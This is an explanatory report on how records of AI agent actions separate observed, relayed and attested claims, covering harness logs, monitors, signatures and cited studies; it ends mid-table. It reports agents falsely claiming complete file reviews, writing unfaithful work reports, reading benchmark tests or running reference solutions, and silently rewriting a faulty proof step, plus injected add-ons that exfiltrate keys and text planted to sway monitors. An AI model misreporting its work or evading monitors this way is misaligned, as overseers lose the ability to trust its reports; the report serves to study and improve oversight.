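# Separating observed, relayed and attested claims in records of AI agent actions

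## Who writes the record of an agent's actions

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files, query databases and send messages. NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines an agent system in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools. NIST adds that such systems can contain several sub-agents and can run with little or no human oversight. When nobody watches a run, people learn what the agent did from its record, the stored account of the run. Engineers read these records to find the step that failed, and regulation increasingly requires operators to keep them, as *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out.

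Whoever writes an entry in a record of an agent's actions may have observed the event directly, may be relaying what someone else reported, or may be filing a statement that another party vouches for. These claims can look the same in a log file. To tell them apart, a reader has to know which parties handle the agent's actions and what each of them can see.

### One tool call, from the model to the outside service

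A model on its own only produces text. The harness, which some engineers call a scaffold, is the software that feeds the model its input, carries out the actions the model requests and usually writes the log. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. The harness sends the model a prompt assembled from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a few facts such as the current folder, and the user's request. The model returns either a final reply or a tool call, which is a structured request containing the name of a tool (`shell`, say), the arguments (the command to run and the folder to run it in) and an identifier. The harness, not the model, runs the command. It then appends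 the output to the conversation under the same identifier and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This can go on for hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces a message for the user without requesting another tool call. Bolin's example of this final message is "I added the architecture.md you asked for".

The resulting conversation contains both output that the harness collected from a running process and prose that the model wrote. These two very different kinds of text appear in one list, in order of arrival.

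Some tools run outside the harness's own machine, and many agents reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tool servers. Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, which limits access to files and the network, but it leaves tools from MCP servers to enforce their own guardrails. For an outside tool, the harness has the request it sent and the answer it received, but no record of what happened in between. An operator can put a gateway between the agent and the tool servers. The vendor Future AGI describes an MCP gateway as a router that applies policy (which tools, which users, which arguments) and records traces. The outside service that does the work may also keep its own log.

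So at least four parties could write down something about a single tool call:

| Party | Has its own access to | Has only from others, or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Company serving the model | Prompts that arrived, replies it sent | What the command did, which reaches it as text in the next prompt |
| Harness | Replies it received, commands it started, output it collected | What went on inside an outside service |
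| Gateway | Requests and answers that crossed it | Commands the harness ran locally |
| Outside service | The work it did on request | Who first wanted the work, and why |

In practice, most of these accounts do not reach the reader, and the harness is usually the only writer. The company serving the model may have kept nothing. For example, OpenAI does not store data for Codex customers who opt for "zero data retention". But a harness must call the model and act on the environment, and Dai and colleagues use these two points as places where a party outside the harness can keep its own account of the same run.

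The monitor is missing from the table because it has no fixed place. A monitor is any person or program that watches an agent and writes or judges records of what it did. It can be a few lines of code inside the harness, a filter attached to the gateway, another model that reads finished logs, or an employee watching in a browser. What a monitor can observe depends on its position. For example, a monitor that reads the harness's log the next morning has seen only the log, not the test run recorded in it.

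Real deployments often have longer chains. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) traces responsibility from user to agent to skill (a packaged add-on, often from a third party) to tool to service. In one scenario, agent A delegates a task to agent B, and B invokes a skill that calls an outside service and gets sensitive data back. The log records B's call but not A's delegation, so a reader cannot tell from it who started the task.

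### Three histories behind "tests passed"

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a login page that lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty. (Anthropic uses this bug to illustrate how to grade a coding agent.) The project has a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and compare the results with what the developers expect. The agent reads the code, edits a file and finishes. The log of the run contains the line "tests passed".

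The harness, acting as the monitor, may have started the test suite as a process, waited for it to end and recorded the status code, which by convention is zero for success. A reader who knows this happened can conclude that a particular command, run in a particular folder at a particular time, succeeded. The reader cannot conclude from this alone that the login page is now safe, because the suite may contain no test for empty passwords, or the agent may have edited the file again afterwards.

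The agent may also have written "all tests passed" in its closing message, which the logging code then shortened to two words. In that case, a reader can conclude that the agent wrote that sentence, but has only the agent's word about the tests themselves. The agent's claim could well be right, but it may have run the whole suite, part of it, or none of it. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run, which is the complete record of it, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. In its example, a travel agent's transcript can end with "Your flight has been booked", while the outcome depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

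Alternatively, an outside build service, which compiles and tests code on its own machines, may have fetched the agent's change, run the test suite and signed a statement of the result. *Software attestations*, part of the widely used SLSA framework for securing the software supply chain, defines an attestation as an authenticated statement about a software artifact, and says the signature only identifies who created the statement. A reader who checks the signature can conclude that the build service, or someone holding its key, made this statement about this exact version of the code. To conclude that the tests passed, the reader also has to trust the service.

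A signed result can be much more specific than the line in the log. The open-source project in-toto maintains a format for verifiable claims about how software is produced. Its test-result type, in a copy of the code on pkg.go.dev, has fields for the overall result, the configuration, and the names of the tests that passed, failed or gave warnings. Not all signed build statements cover tests. Those in GitHub's *Artifact attestations* link software to its repository, source version and build instructions, and GitHub warns that they do not guarantee that the software is secure. GitHub also advises developers not to sign frequent builds used only for automated testing. A team that follows this advice will often have no signed statement for an ordinary bug fix, so a reader should not assume that one supports the log line.

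The two words fit all of these histories equally well, and a longer log does not necessarily help. Nian and colleagues prove that when a program checks a rule against a record, compliance is undecidable if the record format leaves out a field the rule depends on, however many events the log contains. For example, a rule might say that no change may go live without a test result from the build service. If the log has no field for where a test result came from, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent obeyed.

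### Observed, relayed and attested claims

An *observed claim* is about something the writer detected itself, from a stated position. The harness that started the test process and read its status code can make one. A *relayed claim* is one the writer received from someone else and passed on without checking, such as the agent's closing message copied into the log. An *attested claim* is one that an identified party other than the agent and the monitor vouches for, usually with a signature. The standard example is the build service's statement.

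This threefold division is a convenient way to sort the material, not an established standard. The closest published scheme is in *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do. It classifies the links in a record by origin. "Instrumented" links are ones the runtime emitted as it ran, "inferred" links are judgments a model or a person made afterwards, and "declared" links are ones the agent reported about itself. The survey rates declared links the weakest. As the inferred category shows, records also contain conclusions. For example, a monitor's verdict that the agent broke a rule is inferred from other claims, so any weakness in those claims also weakens the verdict.

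Whether a claim is observed, relayed or attested depends on both what it says and who writes it. For example, a monitor might receive an agent's messages but have no access to the test process. If the agent reports success and the monitor writes "agent reported that tests passed", the claim is observed, because the monitor received the message. If the monitor writes "tests passed", the claim is relayed. The evidence is the same in both cases, but the second entry is about the tests rather than the message. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction for a model's written reasoning. The log can show that the model wrote a certain explanation, but the explanation is not an observation of the computation that produced the answer.

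The type of claim also depends on who writes the record. When the build service runs the test suite and records "tests passed" in its own log, the entry is an observed claim. When the service reports the result in an unsigned reply and the harness copies it into its own log, the same words are a relayed claim. Entries therefore can't be classified by their wording or by the event they describe.

A claim can also be of more than one kind, because the kinds describe two separate things. "Observed" and "relayed" describe whether the writer had its own access to the event, while "attested" concerns who stands behind the claim.

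When an agent downloads a signed statement from the build service and the harness stores it in the log, the harness is relaying a claim about tests it did not observe. The claim is still attested, because a reader can check the service's signature without trusting the agent or the harness. This works only if the harness stored the whole signed statement. If it stored only a summary, such as "build service: tests passed", the reader has no signature to check, and the claim is merely relayed even though it names the service.

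An outside party can also back a claim without having had access to the events it describes. For example, a release service might sign a form on which the agent itself filled in the line about tests. The signature is genuine and comes from an identified outside party, but that party saw no more of the tests than the reader did. Readers of any attested claim therefore have reason to ask how the signer came to know it.

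Wang and colleagues also separate a record's origin from what they call its assurance, which can be logged, tamper-evident or attested. These levels describe how well a trace resists later modification. In this report, by contrast, "attested" means that an outside party vouches for the claim's content.

### Hashes, signatures and hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. According to NIST, it should be computationally infeasible to find an input that produces a given output, or two inputs that produce the same output. The string can therefore be used to identify the data. If the build service's statement contains the hash of the repaired code, attaching the statement to different code creates a detectable mismatch.

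A digital signature links data to the holder of a secret key. The signer usually hashes the data and applies the secret key to the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. NIST's glossary entry for *digital signature* lists three services: evidence of origin, evidence that the data has not changed, and non-repudiation, meaning that the signer cannot credibly deny having signed. None of these services establishes that the signed data is true. A signature scheme may also become insecure over time. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in NIST's post-quantum standards, so anyone who will need to check signatures years from now should ask which scheme produced them.

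A hash chain applies fingerprints to a whole log. Each entry carries a hash computed from its own content and from the hash before it. In simplified form, with $D_j$ for the content of entry $j$ and $H$ for the hash function,

$$Y_j = H(Y_{j-1}, D_j).$$

In a hash-chained log, if someone alters entry 40 of a hundred, its hash no longer matches. Correcting that hash breaks the match at entry 41, and so on through the last entry. One reliable copy of the latest hash is therefore enough to check everything before it. If there is no such copy and the hashes don't depend on a secret key, a person in control of the log could alter entry 40 and recompute all the later hashes. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey address this by having the machine authenticate each entry with a key, then replace the key with its own hash and destroy the old one. An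 intruder finds only the current key and cannot derive the earlier keys needed to forge older entries.

These tools protect integrity, the property that a record has not changed since someone wrote it. Nian and colleagues grade it on four levels: no protection, append-only logs, hash-chained logs and signed logs. A harness that signs its own log can reach the top level without any outside party vouching for any entry. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge a corresponding limit in their own scheme, which is that once an attacker controls the machine, the attacker can make it write anything to the log. A harness can also record a false claim by mistake. If it copies "tests passed" from the agent's closing message into a hash-chained log, the chain will verify whether or not anyone ran the tests.

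## Observed claims: what a monitor saw for itself

An observed claim covers only what the writer's own sensor detected. A harness that read the test command's status code can record that `pytest` exited with status 0 at 14:02. Recording "tests passed" goes slightly further, because it assumes that the command ran the tests and that its status reflects their results. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) draws a similar boundary for loggers. A log entry supports the claim that an event passed through the logging path, provided nothing can silently bypass the logger, but it does not establish that the logger captured every relevant event.

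### Five positions

| Position of the sensor | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness | The test command exited with status 0 | The programs that the command started did nothing else |
| On the model's traffic | The model requested the test command, and a later prompt contained "12 passed" | Any test ran |
| At a tool gateway | A request to send an email crossed at 14:05, and the mail tool answered "success" | The email reached anyone |
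| At the operating system | The test program started and opened `login.py` | The tests check what the user cares about |
| At the receiving service | The mail server accepted the message | The recipient read it |

The harness collects exit codes and output itself, but it records a whole tool call as one action, which can hide what happens during the call. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that runs an agent in a small virtual machine and records its system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open files, start processes or use the network. In the paper's example, an attacker has tampered with a citation-checking add-on so that it tells the agent to run a script. The script uploads the user's private login keys to an outside server and then performs the expected check. The harness log shows one command with exit status 0, but the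 system calls show a program opening a key file and connecting to the attacker's server.

The exit status in the harness log came from the process, not from the model, so Bühler and colleagues' description of the log as the agent's report about itself is too broad for this report. But the harness did not itself observe what happened inside the script.

A sensor on the model's traffic reads the messages between the harness and the model. Encryption protects these messages in transit, so *AgentSight* (2025) intercepts them on the agent's own machine. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this by attaching probes to the encryption library. The probes copy each request just before encryption and each reply just after decryption. Such a sensor captures the exact wording of the model's request to run the tests. But "12 passed" in the next prompt is a relayed claim, even if the sensor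 copied it exactly, because the sensor did not observe the test run.

A gateway can log a good deal without reading any content. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes one whose basic record contains the time, the tool's address, the operation and the outcome. For an email, this record would omit the message text, and the outcome would be whatever the mail tool returned. Web services normally return the code HTTP 200 for a successful request, and cloud monitoring software treats it as a sign of health, but *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) warns that the code is not evidence of correctness.

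The operating system offers the most detailed view of local activity. In one run that Bühler and colleagues examined, the harness logged a piece of code as a single action, while the system calls showed it contacting a bibliographic database 35 times to look up seven titles. They also looked at 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent had passed all the tests in all three runs. "Tests passed" was accurate every time, but in six combinations the agent had read the benchmark's own test files during at least one run, and in two it had executed the reference solution supplied with the task.

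A monitor in this position cannot observe the purpose of an action. Bao and colleagues point out that whether a write to the system's schedule of recurring jobs is harmless or malicious depends on the request behind it, and that request is inside an encrypted stream. Many sensors also follow only the agent's own processes. In one attack, an agent schedules an hourly job and exits, and an hour later the system's scheduler runs the job and opens a connection to the attacker. AgentLoupe catches this by labelling each file the agent writes with the model interaction that led to it, then passing the label to any process that opens the file. It traced the attack correctly in a case study, but Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often the labels create false links or miss real ones.

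The receiving service observes its own work, which no other party can do. Even so, its knowledge may stop well short of what the reader wants. Under the internet's mail rules, as reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Reliable Mail Receipt*, a server that answers "250 OK" accepts responsibility for delivering the message or relaying it onward. Delivery can still fail afterwards, in which case the server must send a notification. Delivery acknowledgement is one of the examples that Saltzer, Reed and Clark, in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, use to argue that some functions belong in the application rather than the network. Lecture notes from Temple University explain why: an application wants to know whether the target machine acted on the message, and only the application at the other end can confirm that. (If the service signs its answer, it also makes an attested claim.)

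### From an event to a finding

Records of agents usually contain more than raw sensor data. In *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) proposes A-IDS, a conceptual and untested design that looks for security problems in an agent's work while the work is under way. It is useful here mainly because it separates an event, a record, an observation, an evidence claim and a security finding, which a person reading a log can easily confuse.

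Suppose a company requires a human reviewer to approve the login repair before the agent puts it live. If the reviewer approves by phone, no sensor in the system will detect the approval itself.

The record is the technical trace of the event, such as a line in the approval tool's log. The logger may be down when the approval happens, or the approval may bypass it.

An observation is one or more records put into a standard form that gives the event type, actor, object, time, source, policy version and a pointer to the evidence. Errors can enter in several ways. Two people may share an account, which hides who gave an approval. Differences between clocks may make it unclear whether the approval came before a release. The software may count a duplicate record as a second approval.

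An evidence claim states a limited property of the records or observations, for example that the approval record has not changed since 14:10. The danger is claiming more than the mechanism supports, such as treating an intact record as proof that the reviewer had the authority to approve.

A security finding reports that the claims deviate from an expectation, in this case the approval rule. Accurate claims can still lead to a wrong finding if the rule is incomplete or the monitor applies an outdated version. Brömme adds that a compromised monitor can issue a well-formed but false finding.

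Brömme's "observation" is a little broader than this report's "observed claim", because it may involve matching identities and merging records from several writers. A finding is clearly an inferred claim. A careful record-keeper stores it separately from the entries it is based on, so that a reader who doubts the finding can check them.

### Sending a request and seeing its effect

An agent's log may contain "email sent" when the harness has only handed a request to the mail tool. A draft specification by Mih (2026), *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT*, tries to prevent this confusion. SCITT is a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, and its architecture lets parties register signed statements in append-only logs. The draft is an individual submission and not an adopted standard. It defines a "capsule",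 a record of one agent action, in which the effect of the action has one of five statuses:

- *planned*: the agent intended the action, but nothing went out.
- *dispatched*: the request went out, and the writer has not observed a result.
- *confirmed*: the writer observed a response and stored its hash.
- *failed*: the system carrying out the action reported a failure.
- *reverted*: someone undid an effect that had taken place.

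A confirmed effect must carry the hash of a response, which a dispatched effect must not have. Software that checks capsules has to reject a confirmed effect without this hash. This rule should catch a harness that carelessly logs success as soon as it has sent the request. It offers less protection against a dishonest writer, who could supply the hash of an invented response, because the basic check requires only a well-formed hash and does not involve the response itself.

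Mih also separates an effect's status from who vouches for it. `gate_executed` means that the action passed through the component that approves actions, and that this component observed the effect at that boundary. `runtime_claimed` means that the component only gave permission, and that the software running the agent asserted that the action was complete. A capsule can therefore be both "confirmed" and `runtime_claimed`, in which case the confirmation is a relayed claim for the approving component.

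Even a well-supported "confirmed" records only what response came back, not whether the action took effect. In Mih's example, an attacker intercepts a request and returns a false success message. An honest harness would then produce a "confirmed" capsule for an effect that never happened. The draft relies on later statements from independent sources to contradict such a record.

The opposite mistake is to assume that an action had no effect because no response arrived. If the harness times out after dispatching an email, the email may well have been sent, and an agent that retries may send it twice. The draft requires the writer to mark such an action as dispatched but unconfirmed. Only an action that times out before dispatch counts as having had no effect.

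*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) approaches the same boundary through the agent's credentials. The agent never holds passwords or keys. A separate program, the authenticator, keeps the keys in secure hardware. It checks each request to an outside service against a "mandate", in which a named person has set out what the agent may do, and then signs or refuses the request. Because every request that needs a credential must go through the authenticator, it can observe these requests without monitoring the operating system. Each time it signs or refuses, it writes one record of the agent, the mandate, the action, the target and the decision. It signs these records with its own key, which the agent cannot use.

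Running a local test suite or editing a file requires no credential, so the authenticator cannot observe it. The harness can report such actions, but the authenticator labels them "runtime-reported". In the login example, the authenticator would record the push of the repaired code to the company's repository from its own observation, but it would add the label to "tests passed". A reader could then tell from the record which entries depend on the harness.

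The authenticator's own entries also have limits. It observes a request for a signature and its own decision, both of which come before the service does anything, so an outcome of "allowed" is closer to Mih's "planned" than to "confirmed". The name of the service comes from the harness, which reads it from the live network connection. Ganesan chose this arrangement so that the model cannot misdirect a signature. That seems sensible, but it makes one field of a signed record depend on another program's observation. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation.

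### An exit code without output

Suppose a monitor can read the test command's exit code but not its output. It can detect that some process ended with status 0, but not how many tests the suite ran or skipped.

A monitor that records a command's exit status may have the status of the wrong process. Developers often run a command such as `pytest | tee results.txt`, which prints the test results and copies them to a file. By default, shells such as Bash report the status of the last program in the line, here `tee`, so the command can return 0 even when half of the tests have failed.

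A check's output does not always show what the check tested. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, asked Codex to speed up an experiment pipeline and then verify it, including with a check against a live outside service. The check tested only whether a response was present and correctly formed, and the pipeline could reuse stored responses. All four checks passed, and Codex reported that the verification had succeeded. In a second run with a review tool, Codex looked at where the response had come from and found that the checks had made no live requests. It corrected its report, stating that the connection to the service remained unverified. In both runs, the passes were real observations, but only of a stored file.

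A monitor in this position should record the exact command and its status, and leave the claim "tests passed" to a writer who can see the results.

### A sensor that detects nothing

"No violation" can mean that a sensor monitored the right place and detected nothing wrong, or that it was switched off, monitored somewhere else or had no rule for what happened.

Bühler and colleagues gave an agent add-ons containing malicious instructions, testing five kinds of attack five times each. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs, and AgentSpy raised an alert in 14 of those. The four it missed were all the same kind of attack, in which a script added a malicious address to the project's settings for sharing code. The agent was allowed to write to the folder containing those settings, so the change broke no rules. AgentSpy also raised no alerts in the 32 runs without an attack. Its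 silence was therefore informative, but it showed only that no system call had matched a rule.

A-IDS checks separately whether a matching event was found and whether the monitor could have detected one. An expected event that has come due is "Observed" if there is a valid match. Without one, it is "Unobserved" if every required source was working and covered the relevant period, and "Unknown" if a source had a gap or its condition is unclear. "Violated" requires positive evidence that something contrary to the rule happened. "Unobserved" does not prove that the event didn't happen, since a reviewer may, for example, have approved by phone.

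Brömme also defines a ratio for how many of the expected events a monitor has matched,

$$C_t = \frac{M_t}{|D_t|},$$

where $D_t$ is the set of mandatory events due by time $t$ and $M_t$ is the number of them that are Observed. If ten events are due, of which seven are Observed, one is Unobserved and two are Unknown, the ratio is 0.7. The list of expected events has to come from somewhere other than the log. If an operator compiled it from the log, any event missing from the log would also be missing from the denominator, and the ratio would look perfect.

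Ganesan's design addresses the same problem more simply. Its authenticator emits a signed "heartbeat" at intervals, so a reader can tell a quiet period from one in which the authenticator was not running.

### A language model's verdict on a transcript

Many monitors are language models that read an agent's transcript and write something like "the agent followed its instructions". Such a monitor has observed only the transcript. When it concludes that the tests passed or that the agent behaved well, it is inferring this about events it had no access to.

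Reading an exit code also takes some interpretation, but anyone can state the rule for it and apply it again with the same result. A model's verdict depends on which passages influenced it and how strongly, which is presumably why Mih's draft forbids checking software from using a model to re-check a result. A capable model may still detect a problem that no simple sensor could, but its accuracy has to be established by testing, even if it has read the whole log.

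A monitor's verdict may also not be independent of the agent, because much of a transcript may be the agent's own prose and a favourable verdict may only repeat the agent's account. Brömme argues that a model reading material from the monitored process should not count as separate confirmation of that process. The material may also contain instructions aimed at the monitor, which an agent can plant through an action that breaks no rule.

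Sun and colleagues tested how well models make these inferences. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, asks a monitor to find consequential decisions that a user would want to check, and to point to the evidence for them. It has three parts with 100 examples each, all from software engineering:

- *SpecGAP* removes requirements from a task description, 484 in total. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the shortened description no longer specifies.
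- *SilentSwap* puts five changes into each code repository, each contradicting the documentation. The existing tests still pass.
- *FeedbackTrace* uses real sessions between users and coding agents, cut off just before the user objected to something. The monitor has to identify the decision that caused the objection.

SilentSwap bears directly on the login example. In each of its 100 repositories, five changes made the software depart from its documentation. Sun and colleagues checked that the existing test suite passed with all five changes in place, and that a test written specifically for each change failed. A harness could therefore truthfully have recorded that the existing tests passed in every repository, despite the five departures.

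Eight models served as monitors, first with the original material and then with the paper's own method, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph (EBG). EBG uses fixed rules to group related pieces of evidence and link them to their sources before the model reads them. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives the lowest and highest among the eight models.

| Part | What the score measures | Original material | With EBG |
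|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Identifying the missing requirements, with a penalty for wrong ones | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| SilentSwap | Locating the changed lines of code | 0.26–0.56 | 0.41–0.71 |
| FeedbackTrace | Citing at least one correct piece of evidence | 0.34–0.55 | 0.37–0.61 |

Better organisation of the evidence helps, but even the best monitors with EBG cited no correct evidence in 39 of the 100 real sessions.

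False alarms were also a problem. A separate test used sessions with and without a decision worth raising. GPT-5.6 Luna, reading the original logs, flagged 90% of the sessions with such a decision and 88% of those without one, so its alerts barely helped to tell the two apart. GLM-5.3 with EBG was far more selective, flagging 54% and 16% respectively, but it missed nearly half of the sessions that warranted an alert.

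Sun and colleagues' analysis of failures is their most useful result for distinguishing observation from inference. They examined the FeedbackTrace cases that three of the monitors got wrong even with EBG, which numbered between 55 and 66 out of 100 depending on the monitor and the grading model. In every case, the monitor's input contained the complete events it needed. The monitors drew wrong or incomplete inferences from evidence they had already observed, so a better sensor would not have helped.

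These scores probably understate what models can do as monitors, because Sun and colleagues ran all eight with reasoning switched off or set low. Models also graded some of the answers, and the two graders differed noticeably on whether a monitor had identified the right decision in FeedbackTrace. Even with higher scores, a monitor's verdict would still be a judgment rather than an observation. A-IDS treats a model's judgment as a limited claim and records the model's version, input and output with it. For the login repair, the entry would read "model M, given this transcript, concluded that the tests passed", with a pointer to the exit code or closing message the model relied on.

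## Relayed claims: what a monitor was told and passed on

A monitor that cannot see the test process must either relay the agent's unchecked account of the tests or omit them. A relayed claim is only as reliable as its source, and people and programs can easily lose track of that source as they copy the claim between records.

### From a subagent to an incident file

Suppose the agent repairing the login page hands the testing to a subagent, a second agent that does one part of the job and sends back a summary. The subagent runs only the tests for the login page. Three weeks later someone breaks into an account through the password-reset page, which the repair had damaged, and an employee opens an incident file. By then five records contain a claim about the tests:

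| Record | Wording | What the writer had |
|---|---|---|
| Subagent's reply | "I ran the login tests and they pass" | The output of the login tests |
| Main agent's notes | "Subagent says the login tests pass" | The subagent's reply |
| Main agent's final report | "Login fixed, all tests pass" | The subagent's reply |
| Dashboard | "Tests: passed" | The final report |
| Incident file | "The change passed all tests before release" | The dashboard |

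In the final report, the main agent changed "the login tests" to "all tests", which made the claim false. It also dropped the words "subagent says", so the employee reading the dashboard cannot tell that the claim began as a message from a subagent.

Those words tend to disappear because summaries have to be short and "the agent says" looks like padding. A dashboard may also have a field for the test status but none for who supplied it. Once the source has been left out, only someone who still has the earlier record can put it back. The incident file, the dashboard and the final report all contain the same claim about the tests, but they add no evidence beyond the subagent's reply, since none of their writers saw the tests run.

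### False originals, distorted copies and missing sources

A monitor can copy a false claim perfectly. If the subagent never ran the tests and said that they passed, the entry "subagent reported that tests passed" is accurate and the tests are still unverified. Comparing the copies with each other won't reveal the problem, because they all match. Someone has to go back to the event, for example by looking for the test command in the harness's log. (The legal rule against hearsay responds to a similar difficulty.)

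In other cases the original claim was sound and the writer changed it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent investigating why an audio player was silent. The agent delegated part of the assessment, and the response suggested that one component *might* not be receiving any audio. The agent's final report stated as fact that this component produces a stream without audio data, causing the silence. Later diagnostics never isolated the component as the cause. A reader can detect this kind of distortion by comparing the report with the delegated assessment, if the assessment was kept.

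A writer can also repeat a claim but omit its source. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 provides an example. It includes a review of the card's own alignment section by another model, Claude Mythos 5, which compared a near-final draft with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 wrote that internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and said it planned to analyse multi-agent settings in future, but it published no rate for the behaviour.

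*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) quotes the same words as an acknowledgement in Anthropic's card. That is defensible, since the company published the review and largely endorsed it. But a reader of the later paper would not learn that a model wrote the sentence or that it rested on preliminary measurements, so the finding appears more certain there than in the original, although nobody has added any evidence.

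### Reviews that agents reported as complete

How much this matters depends on how often agents' own accounts are wrong. Smyth and colleagues built a test suite, OverclaimBench, to measure one kind of error, in which an agent says or implies that it has reviewed a set of files without opening all of them.

The suite has five scenarios. Three involve code (a security audit, an infrastructure review and a decision on whether to release a payments service), and two involve documents (vetting mathematical proofs and planning a software team's work). Each has 100 to 519 files to review and one to four planted defects. The agents were under no pressure to cheat, and the prompts asked them to report how they had scoped the review. The files also fitted in each proprietary model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so lack of room does not explain the gaps.

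Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' harnesses: Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, Grok-4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four open-weight models ran in Claude Code: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini refused the three code scenarios, leaving 1,140 runs.

The definition of a "touched" file is deliberately lenient. A file counts as touched if one line that appears in no other file showed up in the output of any tool, such as a search, used by the main agent or a subagent. An agent that read one such line of every file and claimed to have read them all in full would not count as overclaiming. The results therefore undercount overclaiming by agents that read only parts of files. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines.

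Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each final report with the list of untouched files and sorted the runs.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | n/a |
| Incomplete, and the agent admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Incomplete, and the report did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Incomplete, and the agent claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

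Agents left some files unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they misled the reader, either by making a false claim or by not mentioning the unread files. This rate ranged from 59.0% for Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

False claims and omissions need different checks. When Opus 5 misled the reader, it always made an explicit false claim, which a monitor can compare with the log. In 54 of its 82 incomplete runs, Grok-4.6 did not mention the gap, and it made a false claim in only 8. A monitor that checks each sentence of a report would find no claim about the gap to check in those 54 runs, and might well record "review: done". To catch the omission, it needs a list of the files the agent was supposed to read.

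Agents that left files unread missed more of the planted defects. Those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that touched every file. Those that didn't mention the gap missed 42.0%, and those that admitted it missed the most, 76.8%, but had warned their readers. Whether an agent had read the relevant lines explains most of these differences. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not.

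A model can misreport evidence even after reading it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change, and said it had checked the argument line by line. A monitor that passes on such a summary describes a different proof from the one in the file.

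These rates should not be applied to agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the scenarios large and scattered the evidence, partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. OverclaimBench tests long, tedious reviews, though these are the ones people are most likely to hand over without watching.

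### What changes when subagents do the reading

In a second experiment, which bears more directly on relaying, the three Claude models and the three GPT-5.6 models repeated the five scenarios in 1,200 further runs. The instructions required the agent to use subagents for substantial parts of the review in half of the runs and forbade it in the other half.

| Measure | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
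|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation improved the work. It also made misleading reports less likely overall, because many more reviews were complete. The percentages imply about 276 misleading reports out of 600 without subagents and 183 with them. But when a delegated review had a gap, the reader was almost never told. The increase in the share of incomplete runs with misleading reports came from the Claude models, since the GPT-5.6 models already misled in at least 93% of their incomplete runs without subagents.

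The increase in misleading reports came from reports that left gaps unmentioned. Among incomplete runs, explicit false claims fell from 60.5% to 50.3%, while unmentioned gaps rose from about 20% to 44%. Relaying is a plausible explanation. A main agent that delegates gets summaries back, and if a summary does not list the files the subagent skipped, the main agent may have no information about the gap. The experiment cannot confirm this because Smyth and colleagues merged the subagents' file reads into the transcript before measuring coverage. Their figures therefore do not distinguish a main agent that made up a claim from one that relied on a subagent's summary.

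### Errors in everyday work reports

OverclaimBench was designed to elicit a particular failure, whereas Yang and colleagues studied ordinary work in SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents in public code repositories. They sampled 500 sessions and took at most one report from each, which gave them 435 work reports. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the agent's records up to that point, and another verified the judgments.

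The study found that 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. A claim counts as unfaithful if the records contradict it or if it goes beyond what they establish, so some of these claims may have turned out to be true. The absence of a test was not enough on its own to make a claim unfaithful. The figure combines results from whatever agents the developers were using, so it cannot be assigned to a particular model. The developers had also chosen to publish their logs, so they are early adopters rather than a cross-section of the industry.

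To find out what goes wrong, Yang and colleagues classified a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. This sample favours errors that users noticed. The categories' shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
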